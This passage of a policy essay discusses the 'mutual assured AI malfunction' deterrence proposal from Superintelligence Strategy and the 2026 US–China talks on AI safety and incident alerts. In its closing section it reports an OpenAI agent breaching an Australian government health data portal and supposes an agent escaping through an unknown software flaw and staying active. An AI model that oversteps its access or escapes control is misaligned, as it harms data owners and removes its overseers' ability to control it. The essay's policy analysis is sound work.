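*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, accepts that a bid for dominance would provoke rivals and proposes using their reaction as a deterrent. The proposal is called mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state appears close to a decisive advantage, others would sabotage its project. They could start with spying and covert interference, then move to open cyberattacks on data centres and power supplies, and finally to physical attacks. Since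 every state would expect this, none would try to gain such an advantage.

The paper recommends that governments make these steps clear in advance, build data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people, and be more open about their projects. The last recommendation conflicts with a closed programme, because a rival that can't see what a project is doing has to guess how far along it is, and may attack when there is no immediate threat.

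Critics of this kind of deterrence point out that a nuclear attack is obvious, while nobody has agreed which training run would count as a bid for dominance. Progress may come from a new method that satellites can't see. The threat would also fail to deter a government that doubts its rival would risk a war over a computer program.

Sabotage may not achieve much either. If a developer saves a copy of its model every week, an attack that corrupts a four-month training run sets it back by at most a week of training plus the time needed for repairs. To cause a long delay, the attacker would have to destroy the chips or their power supply, which is much closer to an act of war. The developer could also respond by moving to hidden or better-protected sites, which would make the next attack harder and the rival more suspicious.

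Supporters can reply that the threat of sabotage doesn't need to work perfectly. States already spy on each other's technology and have sabotaged nuclear programmes, so the risk exists whether or not anyone calls it a strategy. This is a good reason to include sabotage in an estimate, but a weaker reason to rely on it for stability, because a deterrent that fails even occasionally could start a war.

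### What has come of the US–China dialogue

Governments can reduce the risk of such mistakes by telling each other about accidents. The United States and China have promised to do so, which is an early test of whether rivals can exchange safety information while keeping their research closed.

The leaders of China and the United States agreed in May 2026 to hold talks on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In September they added a communication channel for AI incidents and set the next round of talks for November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The White House calls the forum the Super Intelligence Dialogue, while China calls it the AI dialogue.

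On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a more ambitious agenda, saying he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents would count, or what should happen after an alert.

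Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new American restrictions on rented chips took effect. China's commerce ministry had already threatened countermeasures, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to the Chinese account reported in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

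The next day Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. In 2024 President Biden and Xi made a narrower agreement that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and the White House published it. The new understanding covers more, but it is much harder to hold either government to it.

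The talks have continued despite a serious dispute over chips, but their public results are mostly statements of intent. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks even the limited results of the September summit may be nearly as much as the US-China relationship allows, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that for an alert system to work, the US and Chinese governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents. He said they would then have to agree how serious an incident must be before they tell each other, and probably assign technical staff. The United States is still considering whether to make such reports compulsory. Until it does, it can share only the incidents it learns about in other ways.

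The channel would also leave out other countries affected by an accident. Australia, an American ally, said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. A warning system between the United States and China would not have required anyone to tell Australia.

Rival governments have previously agreed to exchange warnings about secret programmes. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon, without having to reveal how their weapons worked. AI alerts are harder to separate from secrets, because a report that an agent escaped through an unknown software flaw also reveals the flaw. The first alert could give only the time, the affected systems and whether the agent is still running, which is enough to show that an intrusion was an accident. The developer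 could then fix the flaw before either government shared the details.
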